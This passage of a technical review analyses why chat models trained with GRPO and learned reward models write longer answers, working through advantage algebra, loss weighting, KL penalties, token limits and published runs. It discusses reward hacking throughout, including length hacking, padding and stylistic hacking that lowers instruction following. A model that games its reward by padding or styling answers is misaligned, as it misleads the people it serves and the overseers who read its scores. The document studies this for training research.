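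*Cliff* also tests a setup in which extra text could earn credit. A stronger model finds the first mistake in a wrong solution, and a setting controls how much credit the correct text before the mistake receives. With no added credit, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 65.7% accuracy on mathematics and 1,506 tokens per answer. With full credit, accuracy fell to 64.0% and length rose to 1,959 tokens. Han and colleagues attribute this to length hacking, in which the policy gains reward by drawing out the part it can get right before it reaches the difficult step. This is only one model on one kind of task, but it shows that a policy trained on mathematics can also pad its answers when padding is rewarded.

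### Four answers to one prompt

The next example uses invented numbers. Four answers differ in length and true quality, and the reward model adds 0.001 to the score for every token. The last column gives the advantages the answers would receive if the reward model scored only quality.

| Length in tokens | True quality | Length bonus | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
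| 200 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.34 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −1.41 | −0.45 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +1.41 | +0.45 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.34 |

Longer answers tend to be worse in this group, where the correlation between quality and length is −0.8. Without the bonus, the push would be about −358, towards shorter answers. With the bonus, the correlation between reward and length is 0.32 and the push is 4 × 111.8 × 0.316, or about +141, towards longer answers. The bonus also reduces the advantage of the shortest answer, which is the best of the four, to zero, and the update no longer suppresses the longest answer, which is the worst.

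One such update changes little. If it raised or lowered each answer's probability by 10% of its advantage, the average length would rise from 350 tokens to about 353.5. But the advantages in the next group depend only on how its answers compare with each other, so later updates don't favor length any less simply because the average has risen.

The bonus had to reach a certain size to reverse the direction. If the reward is quality plus a bonus of b per token, then

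$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)=\mathrm{Cov}(q,L)+b\,\sigma_L^2$$

where q is quality. In this group the two terms cancel at b = 0.0008, which is the rate at which quality falls per extra token. A bonus of 0.0007 would still leave a push towards shorter answers. This suggests a typical course for a chat run. While the policy's answers are too brief, useful detail and the length bonus push in the same direction. Once further text is mostly padding, quality starts to fall with length, and growth stops only if the reward model lowers its score for padding by more than it adds for length.

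### Why a tiny bias can be enough

Now suppose all four answers are equally good. Their rewards differ only by the length bonus, and the advantage of each becomes

$$A_i=\frac{b\,(L_i-\bar L)}{b\,\sigma_L}=\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\sigma_L}$$

GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the bias, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 for any positive b, and the push is about 447, three times as strong as in the mixed example. With a bonus of 0.001 per token, the longest answer scores 0.3 above the shortest. With a bonus of one millionth per token, it scores only 0.0003 above. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that smaller gap means raters would choose the longer answer 50.0075% of the time, yet GRPO assigns the same advantages in both cases. In practice, software usually adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this damps only gaps of about that constant's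 size or smaller.

Li and colleagues published closely related algebra for a length term that a developer deliberately adds to the reward. They note that such a term can shape the advantages even when the original reward barely differs between answers. The same is true of a length bonus hidden inside a reward model. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, a paper on length control for open-ended tasks, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) observe that under graded rewards, quality scores within a group often differ only slightly, so near-ties matter in chat training.

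Exact ties in everything but length are rare, however. A reward model's scores also vary with wording, accuracy and plain noise. If these other influences are unrelated to length and have a standard deviation of s within the group, the expected correlation is roughly

$$\rho\approx\frac{b\,\sigma_L}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_L^2+s^2}}$$

In the example, the length bonus alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the other influences vary by the same amount, the correlation between length and score is 0.71. If they vary ten times as much, it is 0.10. Reducing a reward model's length bias therefore helps on prompts where other influences also separate the answers' scores, but helps least where only length separates them. Groups of near-equal answers may also become more common during training if the policy learns to avoid obvious mistakes.

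With binary rewards, a group whose answers all receive the same reward drops out of the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate how often this happens from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems. With eight answers per problem, 44% of groups would be entirely right or entirely wrong. In chat training, a learned reward model will give slightly different scores even to eight equally helpful answers. After normalisation, the squared advantages in such a group average 1, as they do in a group with large differences in quality.

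### What changes without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", that uses the reward minus the group mean and leaves out the standard deviation. The push then becomes

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)L_i=G\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_L\,\rho$$

Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so without the division each group still pushes in the same direction, but with a different strength. For the four equally good answers, the push is now G·b·σ_L², which is 50 with a bonus of 0.001 per token and 0.05 with a bonus of one millionth. A group whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 has a hundred times the influence of one with a standard deviation of 0.01. Prompts whose answers get clearly different scores from the reward model therefore have the most influence on training, and near-ties have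 very little.

Liu, Chen and colleagues had another reason for dropping the division. They train on mathematics, where almost all the answers to a very easy or very hard question get the same reward. The standard deviation of the rewards is then small, and dividing by it gives such questions extra weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can also make gradients unstable. It also shows that the advantage in Dr. GRPO matches, up to a constant factor, the one in REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each answer with the average of the others.

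Bay and Yearick's result shows why near-ties are a larger problem with learned scores. For rewards of 1 and 0, they prove that a group's update equals σ_r times the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect answers. Without the division by σ_r, the factor would be σ_r². In a group of eight, σ_r is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.33 when only one is, so a mixed group of this size can't come close to a tie. A learned reward model's scores, however, can be arbitrarily close together.

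Leaving out the division also has drawbacks. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. For chat, the main drawback is that the scale of the reward model's scores starts to matter. A prompt with widely spread scores will dominate training, even if the spread comes from style. Without the division, the length push from equally good answers also grows with the square of σ_L instead of in proportion to σ_L. On open-ended prompts, where one answer may be three times as long as another, dropping the division could leave much of the push in place.

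### Does the loss add a push of its own?

The calculations so far weight every token in a group equally. GRPO's original objective instead divides each answer's contribution by its length L_i, and researchers disagree about whether this division lengthens answers by itself.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by answer length favors longer answers, at least among wrong ones. An answer with a negative advantage has its penalty spread over its tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token of a short one. Positive advantages are divided the same way, which gives the tokens of short answers a larger boost and leads the policy to prefer brevity among correct answers. They suggest that this bias may explain part of the growth in length that others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also found the same division in several popular open-source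 implementations of PPO, although it isn't in PPO's formula. They guess that programmers carried over a habit from pretraining, where averaging over a text of fixed length is harmless.

Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division by response length and its division by the standard deviation of rewards. In the Dr. GRPO paper's experiments on mathematics, this stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while reasoning performance held up. The experiments don't show which change was responsible, because the method makes both at once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers grow longer but accuracy doesn't improve. A chat developer could easily see the same pattern and switch to Dr. GRPO, though the cause may well be the reward model.

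Fatemi and colleagues object to this argument because a longer answer has not only a larger L_i but also more terms in the sum that L_i divides. They are right about the value of the loss. Right after sampling, when the probability ratios are 1, the average over an answer's tokens equals its advantage at any length. But this doesn't refute the claim about individual tokens, because each token's gradient is still multiplied by 1/L_i.

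Their own explanation starts from the end token. To reduce the loss, training makes an answer's end token less likely if the answer has a negative advantage, which encourages the policy to keep writing, and more likely if the advantage is positive. They also show that, of two correct answers with the same advantage, the shorter one usually receives stronger reinforcement at its first token. This second result comes from the same 1/L_i factor whose importance they dispute. Both papers therefore predict that good answers will get shorter and bad ones longer, but they disagree about why.

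The argument from the end token is also incomplete, because a negative advantage suppresses an answer's ordinary tokens as well. In the simple stopping model, suppressing an answer makes the policy write more only if that answer is shorter than the policy's average. A bad answer that is longer than average pushes the policy towards shorter answers, because the update lowers the probability of continuing at every step before the end token.

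Two other methods change how much weight the tokens get. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) adds up the losses of all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, adopted this averaging so that long answers would not get off too lightly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, put the variants into a single formula, in which the objectives differ only in a weight f_i for each answer:

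$$J=\frac{1}{\sum_j L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{G} f_i\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\ell_{i,t},\qquad f_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{\bar L}{L_i},\quad f_i^{\text{DAPO}}=1,\quad f_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\bar L$$

Here ℓ_{i,t} is the clipped term for one token. Dr. GRPO weights the tokens within a group equally, as DAPO does, but gives more influence to prompts whose answers are long on average. The table shows the GRPO and DAPO weights for the four lengths from the example.

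| Length in tokens | GRPO: weight per token | GRPO: answer's share of the group's weight | DAPO: weight per token | DAPO: answer's share of the group's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.75 | 25% | 1 | 14% |
| 300 | 1.17 | 25% | 1 | 21% |
| 400 | 0.88 | 25% | 1 | 29% |
| 500 | 0.70 | 25% | 1 | 36% |

DAPO gives long answers a larger share of the loss. In mathematics, where wrong answers are often the long ones, this strengthens the penalty on long wrong answers. In chat, a reward model that favors length gives long answers positive advantages more often, and the larger share then reinforces them more strongly. A change that developers made to restrain length could therefore make a chat policy's answers longer.

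The stopping model suggests that the net effect is small. With p set to 1/L̄, so that the model's average length matches the group's, the push per token under DAPO's weights is σ_L·ρ/L̄². Under GRPO's weights it is

$$-\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

For the four answers of mixed quality, both come to about 0.00029. For the four equally good answers, they come to 0.0009 and 0.0011. GRPO's weights reduce the effect of reinforcing the long, favored answers but increase the effect of suppressing the short ones, and the two changes roughly cancel. This model has only one probability of stopping, so it can't represent the pattern Liu, Chen and colleagues describe, in which a policy writes short answers when it succeeds and long ones when it fails. But it does indicate that when scores rise with length, answers will grow with or without the 1/L_i factor.

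The measurements in *λ-GRPO* also suggest that the effect is small. With a Qwen2.5 model of 3 billion parameters, the average answer under GRPO rose to about 950 tokens in the first few steps and then settled at 680–700. With DAPO's averaging, it settled at 660–690. Li and colleagues write their objective for a chat run without the 1/L_i factor, and their Qwen3-8B policy's answers still doubled in length. Their code may not match the published formula, as the mismatch in the PPO implementations shows, but the factor doesn't seem necessary for length inflation.

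*λ-GRPO* itself lets training choose the weights. It standardises each answer's length within the group, rescales the result to a number h_i close to 1, and raises that number to a power λ that training adjusts along with the policy. The final weights are

$$f_i=G\cdot\frac{e^{h_i^{\lambda}}}{\sum_j e^{h_j^{\lambda}}},\qquad h_i=1+\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\sigma_L}$$

At λ = 0, the method is the same as DAPO's averaging. A positive λ gives more weight to tokens in long answers, and a negative λ to tokens in short ones. The effect is small when λ is near zero. At λ = 1, the weights in the four-answer example run from 0.86 for the shortest answer to 1.15 for the longest, a much narrower range than under GRPO. On mathematics, the method improved average accuracy over GRPO by 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points for the three model sizes tested, with answers of about the same length.

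A learnable weight could amplify a reward model's bias. Training adjusts λ to increase the objective, which rises when high-scoring answers get more weight. If the reward model scores long answers higher, λ should rise, and long answers would then count for more in every later update. Wang, Zhao and colleagues could not have observed this because their reward depended on correct final answers and formatting.

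None of these claims about the loss has direct support from chat training with a learned reward model. The experiments on Dr. GRPO and λ-GRPO used mathematics for both training and testing, as did those of Fatemi and colleagues, who also tested on science and engineering questions. *Gazal-R1* adopted token averaging but reported no separate test of its effect on length. Bay and Yearick's theorem covers only rewards of 1 and 0. The covariance formula is algebra, so it holds for any reward, but the step from a positive push to longer answers relies on a simplified account of how a policy ends an answer.

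### What the KL penalty can and can't stop

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that this matters more with a learned reward, because a reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote, and its scores become unreliable as the new policy moves away from them. A verifier doesn't have this problem, and they drop the penalty for mathematics, as do Han and colleagues.

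The penalty is good at preventing strange text. If a policy lengthened its answers by repeating one word, the reference model would give most of those tokens a very low probability, and the penalty would be large. Ordinary padding incurs a much smaller penalty. Once an answer has begun a closing summary, each further word is about as likely under the reference model as under the policy, so the penalty comes mainly from the few points where the policy continues and the reference model would have stopped.

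The stopping model gives a rough estimate of the KL penalty for longer answers. Suppose the reference model's answers average 350 tokens and the policy halves its chance of stopping, so that its answers average 700. The KL divergence is then about 0.31 for a whole answer, or 0.0004 per token. With the weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is less than 0.00002 per token, while typical advantages are around 1. The next update depends on how strongly each affects length at that point. If the policy still produced groups of equally good answers whose lengths varied as in the example, the push towards longer answers would be nearly six times as strong as the penalty's pull towards shorter ones. The two would balance if the correlation between length and reward were about 0.17 instead of 1.

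A KL penalty can slow the growth in length and, if the correlation between length and reward is weak, stop it. A larger β would stop it sooner but would also limit every useful change that the reward model favors. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty's relative effect, because it scales even a tiny length bias up to full-sized advantages while leaving β unchanged. Without the division, even a modest penalty would outweigh a sufficiently small bias.

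The KL penalty can also shorten answers, under conditions that chat training seldom meets. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four problems that it never solved, so all the advantages were zero. Only the KL term updated the model, and its answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers suspect that short answers incur less of the penalty. In chat training, learned scores rarely tie, so the advantages would almost always affect the updates too.

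### What a maximum length can and can't stop

Every training run limits answer length and cuts off any answer that reaches the limit. In mathematics, this works as a penalty. Han and colleagues note that a truncated solution almost always gets zero reward because it never states its final answer, so it receives a negative advantage whenever another solution in the group succeeds. Their own method could credit correct reasoning in an unfinished solution, but they had to treat truncated solutions as entirely wrong to keep training stable.

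The reward model still scores a chat answer that stops in mid-sentence. It may mark the answer down for being incomplete, or it may give a high score to the 500 useful-looking tokens before the cut, and nothing in GRPO guarantees a low score. A truncated answer also lacks an end token, so if its advantage is positive, the update reinforces only decisions to continue. In the count that Han and colleagues use, each truncated answer adds another 2A_i to the push toward longer answers.

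A token limit does cap the growth in length. As more answers reach it, their lengths become more alike, σ_L shrinks, and the push from differences in length weakens, falling to zero when every answer in a group hits the limit. But the limit has no effect on a policy whose answers are all below it. With a limit of 512 tokens, like the one Umer and colleagues used, none of the four answers in the example would be cut, and the average could rise from 350 tokens to nearly 512. A short limit can also hide a reward model's bias, because a developer who sees stable lengths near the limit can't tell whether the policy has settled there or would write twice as much without it.

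## How much longer did answers get in published chat runs, and were they better?

In the clearest published case, a chat model's answers doubled in length over 400 steps of GRPO. An AI judge scored the longer answers much higher, but a benchmark that corrects for length showed only a small gain for one model and a loss for another. Answers grew far less in other runs, and in one of these the scores fell even though the answers seem to have barely grown.

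Four studies describe their training in enough detail to compare. Each includes quality-only runs, in which the reward has no explicit term for length. Li and colleagues and Umer and colleagues used GRPO. Weng and colleagues used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a similar method that also compares answers within a group but computes one probability ratio for the whole answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used PPO, but their runs are a useful comparison because they used the same reward model as two of the other studies.

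| Study | Policy before training | Method and answers per prompt | Training prompts | Reward model | Token limit | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | GRPO, 8 | Prompts from a Chatbot Arena preference dataset | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 400 steps |
| Umer and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GRPO, 8 | UltraFeedback | Their own, trained on Skywork preference data | 512 | 3 passes through the prompts |
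| Weng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, with reasoning | GSPO, 16 | 13,000 on instructions, writing and decisions | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8,192 | 1,000 steps |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base | PPO, 1 | 5,000 from UltraFeedback | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3,072 | 60 rounds of sampling |

Three of the studies use the same reward model, which did much better than older ones on RM-Bench's test of style bias. Any length inflation in these runs therefore happened despite a fairly good reward model.

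### Answers that doubled in length

Li and colleagues tested their policies on Arena-Hard without style control and on AlpacaEval with the length correction.

| Policy | Benchmark | Tokens before and after | Growth | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 1,139 → 2,374 | 108% | 66.6 → 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 737 → 1,993 | 170% | 40.1 → 33.9 |
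| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard | 1,171 → 2,343 | 100% | 77.2 → 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 778 → 1,670 | 115% | 50.2 → 53.5 |

The smaller model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard, which was not corrected for length, and lost 6 on AlpacaEval, which was. This looks like stylistic reward hacking, though the two benchmarks also use different prompts. Arena-Hard's are more demanding, so extra detail may be worth more there. The training prompts, like Arena-Hard's, came from Chatbot Arena, which may have helped the policy on Arena-Hard in particular. An uncorrected AlpacaEval score would show how much of the difference is due to length, but the paper reports only the corrected one.

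The growth doesn't seem to have depended much on how long an answer the question required. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers were about a third shorter on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard. Training added an average of 1,256 tokens per answer on AlpacaEval and 1,235 on Arena-Hard. The larger model fits this pattern less well, since its answers grew by 892 tokens on AlpacaEval and 1,172 on Arena-Hard.

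The corrected scores may still be too high. AlpacaEval's correction can remove too little of the effect of length when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, as answers of 1,700 to 2,000 tokens may well be. If so, the larger model's 3.3-point gain might be partly due to length, and the smaller model's loss might be larger than measured.

The best evidence that the policies could improve without the extra text comes from matching runs with a length term in the reward. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the quality-only policy, with answers half as long at 1,178 tokens each. The 4-billion-parameter policy scored 44.1 on the corrected AlpacaEval, a rise of 4 points, while the quality-only policy's score fell by 6.

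The token limit did little to hold back the growth in length. The final averages were well below the 4,096 tokens allowed in training, and Li and colleagues report that length rose throughout the run. Their results don't show where it would have stopped rising if training had continued past 400 steps.

### A score that fell without longer answers

The GRPO run by Umer and colleagues had a different problem. They report that the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had peaked and was already falling after three passes through the training prompts, when it was 41.9. The published score for the untrained model is about 22.6. The main results don't give the peak, but an appendix lists 43.2 for GRPO with the same kind of reward model, which may be the score at an earlier checkpoint. If so, the score fell by only a little over one point.

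The paper gives the final average length as 1,893 tokens, but the unit is probably characters. It lists 3,100 "tokens" for an untrained Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval, while Li and colleagues measured 778 tokens for the same model with reasoning mode off. The ratio is almost exactly four, and English text has roughly four characters per token. A policy trained with a limit of 512 tokens would also be unlikely to average 1,893 afterwards. If the unit is characters, the answers averaged about 470 tokens.

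Training probably didn't lengthen the answers much, though the paper doesn't give their length before training. Answers from two policies that started from the same model and learned directly from preference pairs, without reinforcement learning, averaged 1,837 and 1,825 on the same measure, and the GRPO policy's answers were only 3–4% longer. Its length-controlled win rate was slightly higher than its uncorrected one, 41.9 against 40.5, so its length gave it no net advantage with the judge.

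The 512-token limit may explain this. An average of about 470 tokens leaves little room for growth, and if answers during training were of similar length, many must have reached the limit. The run therefore isn't evidence that this reward model was free of length bias.

Another run in the same paper used a reward model that scores several dimensions of quality separately, with the paper's safeguard against over-optimisation switched off. The length-controlled win rate rose from 49.7 after the first pass to 55.9 after the second, then fell to 52.8, 51.5 and 47.8 over the next three. The average length was 1,718 after the first pass and 1,742 after the third, an increase of just over 1%.

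Umer and colleagues think that a policy trained on a single score concentrates on whichever aspect of quality affects that score most, but they don't identify that aspect in their GRPO run. Stable length rules out reward hacking through longer answers, but not other forms, such as exploiting formatting or tone. A limit on length might make those forms more likely, because the policy can't raise its score much by writing more. The decline could also come from errors unrelated to style.

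### Longer reasoning or longer answers?

Some chat models write out their reasoning before they answer. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to do this on chat prompts with a reward model (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, cited by Yin and colleagues). The policies that Weng and colleagues trained also reason first, and their token counts include both the reasoning and the answer. Across three benchmarks, the average count rose 11% for Qwen3-4B, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens, and 10% for GLM-4.7-Flash, from 6,571 to 7,199.

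These figures can't be compared directly with the doubling in the runs without reasoning. Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and an 800-token answer. If training lengthens only the answer, to 1,200 tokens, the total rises by about 10.5%, but the user gets an answer that is 50% longer. The total would rise by the same amount if the reasoning grew by 400 tokens and the answer stayed the same length.

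If the reward model scores only the final answer, extra reasoning can't raise the score directly. But GRPO gives the reasoning tokens the same advantage as the answer tokens, so reasoning will grow if responses with more of it tend to end in higher-scoring answers. Those answers might score higher because the model catches more of its mistakes while reasoning. In that case the growth isn't reward hacking, although it makes the model slower and more expensive to run. They might also score higher because more planning leads to longer and more heavily formatted answers, in which case the reward model's bias toward such answers has indirectly lengthened the reasoning.

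Researchers need to measure the reasoning and the answer separately to tell these cases apart. The length control in Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron 3 Nano does this by splitting each response at the marker that ends the reasoning. Weng and colleagues used that method as a baseline, but they report only total length for their quality-only runs.

Qwen3-4B's responses grew by 32% on creative writing, from 2,004 to 2,638 tokens, but by only 5% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, where they already averaged 6,823 tokens. This is partial evidence that the answers themselves got longer, since creative writing can easily be extended. But the limit of 8,192 tokens during training may also have discouraged growth on prompts that already needed long responses, so the difference doesn't settle whether the added text was in the answers.

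### Higher judge scores and broken instructions

The same study tested whether the trained models were better, with mixed results. GPT-4.1 judged the answers on two benchmarks, the hard prompts and the creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard v2. The third benchmark, IFBench, uses programs to check whether a model followed precise instructions, so a judge's taste doesn't affect the score.

Weng and colleagues also repeated the Qwen3-4B run with two other sources of reward. In one, a language model checked each answer against a list of criteria written for the prompt. In the other, it gave each answer a single overall score.

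| Qwen3-4B | Average tokens | Hard prompts | Creative writing | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,792 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 29.2 |
| Trained with the learned reward model | 4,207 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 26.9 |
| Trained with a list of criteria | 4,125 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 33.1 |
| Trained with an overall score from a language model | 4,248 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 32.9 |

The learned reward model produced by far the largest gain in creative writing, but it was the only one of the three that made the policy worse at following checkable instructions, as measured by IFBench. The drop was small but consistent. All three training runs, each with a different random seed, scored between 26.7 and 27.2, below the untrained model's 29.2. The gap between gains and losses was much larger for GLM-4.7-Flash. Its score rose from 28.3 to 60.2 on hard prompts and from 47.5 to 80.6 on creative writing, but fell from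 53.0 to 40.1 on IFBench. These results come from a single training run, evaluated three times.

The evidence suggests that longer answers didn't cause the drop, at least for Qwen3-4B, although a wordy reply can easily break an instruction about format or length. The two policies trained with other rewards wrote about as much in total and improved on IFBench. Adding a length control to the run with the learned reward model shortened IFBench responses from 2,834 tokens to 1,432, but the score fell slightly further, to 26.0.

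More likely, the learned reward model gives too little weight to exact compliance. A reply that reads well but ignores one instruction may outscore a plainer reply that follows all of them, and the policy would then learn to follow instructions less closely. Weng and colleagues similarly conclude that the change on IFBench depends mainly on the quality reward. They didn't repeat the GLM run with the other two rewards, so it's unclear whether these would have prevented the larger drop.

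The gains in creative writing are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1's scores may have risen because the writing improved, or because GPT-4.1 shares some of the reward model's preferences. The results don't separate the effects of style and content. At least part of the added length was unnecessary, because a version of the same run with a mild length control scored higher on creative writing with fewer tokens (52.6 with 2,301 tokens, compared with 48.2 with 2,638 for the quality-only run).

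### The same reward model with PPO

The PPO runs produced large gains, which remained large after a correction for style. Yin and colleagues started from pretrained models that had not yet learned to act as chat assistants. With 5,000 chat prompts, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 26.5 to 79.4 on Arena-Hard and from 4.3 to 61.2 in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. Style control lowered the final Arena-Hard score by only 2.4 points, to 77.0. The 8-billion-parameter model improved similarly, from 45.6 to 85.1 on Arena-Hard and from 14.2 to 63.6 on AlpacaEval.

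Some of the improvement had little to do with the reward model. The researchers also trained the smaller model on mathematics problems, with a verifier that rewarded only a correct final answer. That policy reached 64.2 on Arena-Hard and 29.9 on AlpacaEval, so training without any reward for good conversation produced almost half of the corrected gain on AlpacaEval. The pretrained model presumably had a lot to learn about giving complete, orderly answers, and almost any sensible training would teach it some of that.

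The chat-trained policy beat the mathematics-trained one on Arena-Hard by 15.2 points before style control and 14.2 after. Length and markdown therefore explain about one point of the difference, as far as style control can measure. The chat-trained policy also did better on tasks with checkable answers, where gains are hard to attribute to style. Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, and its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 58.5 to 82.3.

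The choice of judge mattered much more than style control. The main results use Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a fairly old open model. When the researchers replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained policy's scores fell to 40.5 on Arena-Hard and 21.9 on AlpacaEval. The policy still beat the mathematics-trained one, but by 7.7 and 13.0 points instead of 15.2 and 31.3. The lead narrowed partly because gaps tend to shrink when all win rates are low. In log-odds, it shrinks by only about a fifth on AlpacaEval, but by more than half on Arena-Hard. Some of the original Arena-Hard lead may therefore reflect preferences that Qwen has and Gemini lacks, beyond the effects of length and markdown that style control removes.

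Smaller reward models may have encouraged length more. When Yin and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter reward model with 3- and 4-billion-parameter models from the same family, the policy's uncorrected Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.3 and 81.3, while its length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 54.0 and 53.5. Longer answers could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the two benchmarks' prompts.

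### Why did growth differ so much?

Policy size doesn't seem to affect length growth much in this range, since answers from both of Li and colleagues' models roughly doubled in length on Arena-Hard. Changing the source of the reward had little effect on total length in Weng and colleagues' experiments, where growth ranged from 9% to 12%. Those totals include reasoning as well as answers, so they could hide differences in the answers alone.

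There is better evidence that the training prompts matter. Yin and colleagues changed only the prompts, keeping the same reward model, algorithm and starting model, and found that policies trained on more open-ended prompts wrote longer answers on AlpacaEval. A competition problem leaves less room for optional detail than a request for advice, so the policy has fewer chances to learn that adding detail raises its reward. But all four studies used open-ended prompts in their chat runs, so the type of prompt can't explain much of the difference between them.

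The remaining differences all changed together from one study to the next, and no study tests them one at a time.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small length bonuses. Li and colleagues define the advantage with this division, while Weng and colleagues switched it off. Yin and colleagues used a form of PPO that samples one answer per prompt and compares its reward with a prediction, so there is no group standard deviation to divide by. The study with the largest measured growth used the division, as one would expect from the algebra.

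The first two teams' reward transformations could strengthen this effect. Both teams subtracted a reference score from the reward model's score before applying a sigmoid. Li and colleagues used the score of a particular answer as the reference. Once the policy's answers score well above that reference, the sigmoid compresses the differences between their rewards, so leads of 4 and 5 points become 0.982 and 0.993. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales the small remaining gap back up. Weng and colleagues subtracted the group's median score and halved the difference before applying the sigmoid, partly to avoid this compression. An answer at the median gets 0.5, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.62.

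Near-ties were probably not typical in the GSPO runs. In a length-controlled version of the Qwen3-4B run, the best of the 16 answers scored on average 0.47 higher than the lower-quartile answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the division, groups with such wide gaps influence training far more than near-ties do.

Umer and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens left answers little room to grow. The policies that reason first already used most of their 8,192 tokens on difficult prompts. By contrast, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off began with answers of about 1,200 tokens on Arena-Hard, and those answers could more than triple in length before reaching its limit.

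**How long training lasted.** Yin and colleagues' PPO policy wrote 61,440 answers in training, or 60 rounds of 1,024. If the batch size that Li and colleagues give counts prompts, as it usually does in the software they used, their policy wrote 409,600, nearly seven times as many. Yin and colleagues' policy was also still improving when training ended. Its length-controlled win rate was 34.8 in a 15-round run with 1,000 prompts, 46.4 in a 30-round run with 3,000, and 61.2 in a 60-round run with 5,000. A longer run might have started to depend more on style once the easier gains were gone.

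A pretrained model can raise its reward by learning to answer the question properly. A model that already gives good answers has less room to improve this way, so length may account for more of the difference between its answers. This fits the contrast between the pretrained models that Yin and colleagues trained and the finished chat models that Li and colleagues trained, but those runs also differ in algorithm, prompts and duration.

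The KL penalty is a less convincing explanation. Li and colleagues and Weng and colleagues used the same weight, 0.001, but got very different results. Yin and colleagues used no KL penalty, and style control still removed only a small part of their gain. Umer and colleagues used a weight ten times larger, 0.01, but their short token limit alone could explain the stable length.

### Signs of trouble during training

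The reward curve is a poor warning because it can keep rising while the policy gets worse, a point Umer and colleagues make about ordinary scalar reward models. In their run without a safeguard, the final policy scored 47.8, down from 55.9 three passes earlier. Developers need to test saved checkpoints on a separate benchmark because they could miss the better policy if they looked only at the final one.

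Rising length is easier to notice than to interpret. In the length-controlled chat run by Li and colleagues, answers grew longer, then shortened once performance had stabilised. In their quality-only run, answers kept growing. Some early growth may therefore be useful. Growth that continues after benchmark scores have levelled off is more suspicious, especially if the policy adds about as much text to simple questions as to difficult ones.

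Average length can also level off because answers hit the token limit. Developers can check for this by measuring the share of truncated answers. For a model that reasons first, they need separate averages for the reasoning and the answer, since a modest rise in total length can hide a large change in the length of the answers users read.

Benchmark scores are more informative in pairs. Comparing a judge's scores for the same answers with and without a length correction shows how much of an apparent gain depends on length. Adding a benchmark checked by a program can reveal damage that a judge overlooks. GLM-4.7-Flash would have looked like a clear success on the two Arena-Hard benchmarks alone, but its 13-point drop on IFBench showed that it had become much worse at following instructions exactly.

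The within-group correlation between reward and length could give an earlier warning, because it can show that the reward favours longer answers before answers have grown. It needs no extra sampling, since GRPO already has the reward and length of every answer. Weng and colleagues stored whole groups from steps 100 to 900 of their runs for other calculations. To find out whether a positive correlation reflects bias, a developer could read a few groups in which the scores are close but the longest answer scores highest, and check whether its extra text would help the person who asked.

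## Do policies also learn markdown, hedging and flattery?

Policies can pick up stylistic habits other than verbosity, but the evidence is patchier because few researchers count these habits during training. In several GRPO runs, stock phrases and polite closings spread to a large share of answers. The evidence that policies learn markdown is mostly indirect. The clearest training result on hedging comes from an unusual reward. Tests of ordinary reward models suggest that chat policies would learn to hedge less.

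### Markdown and other formatting

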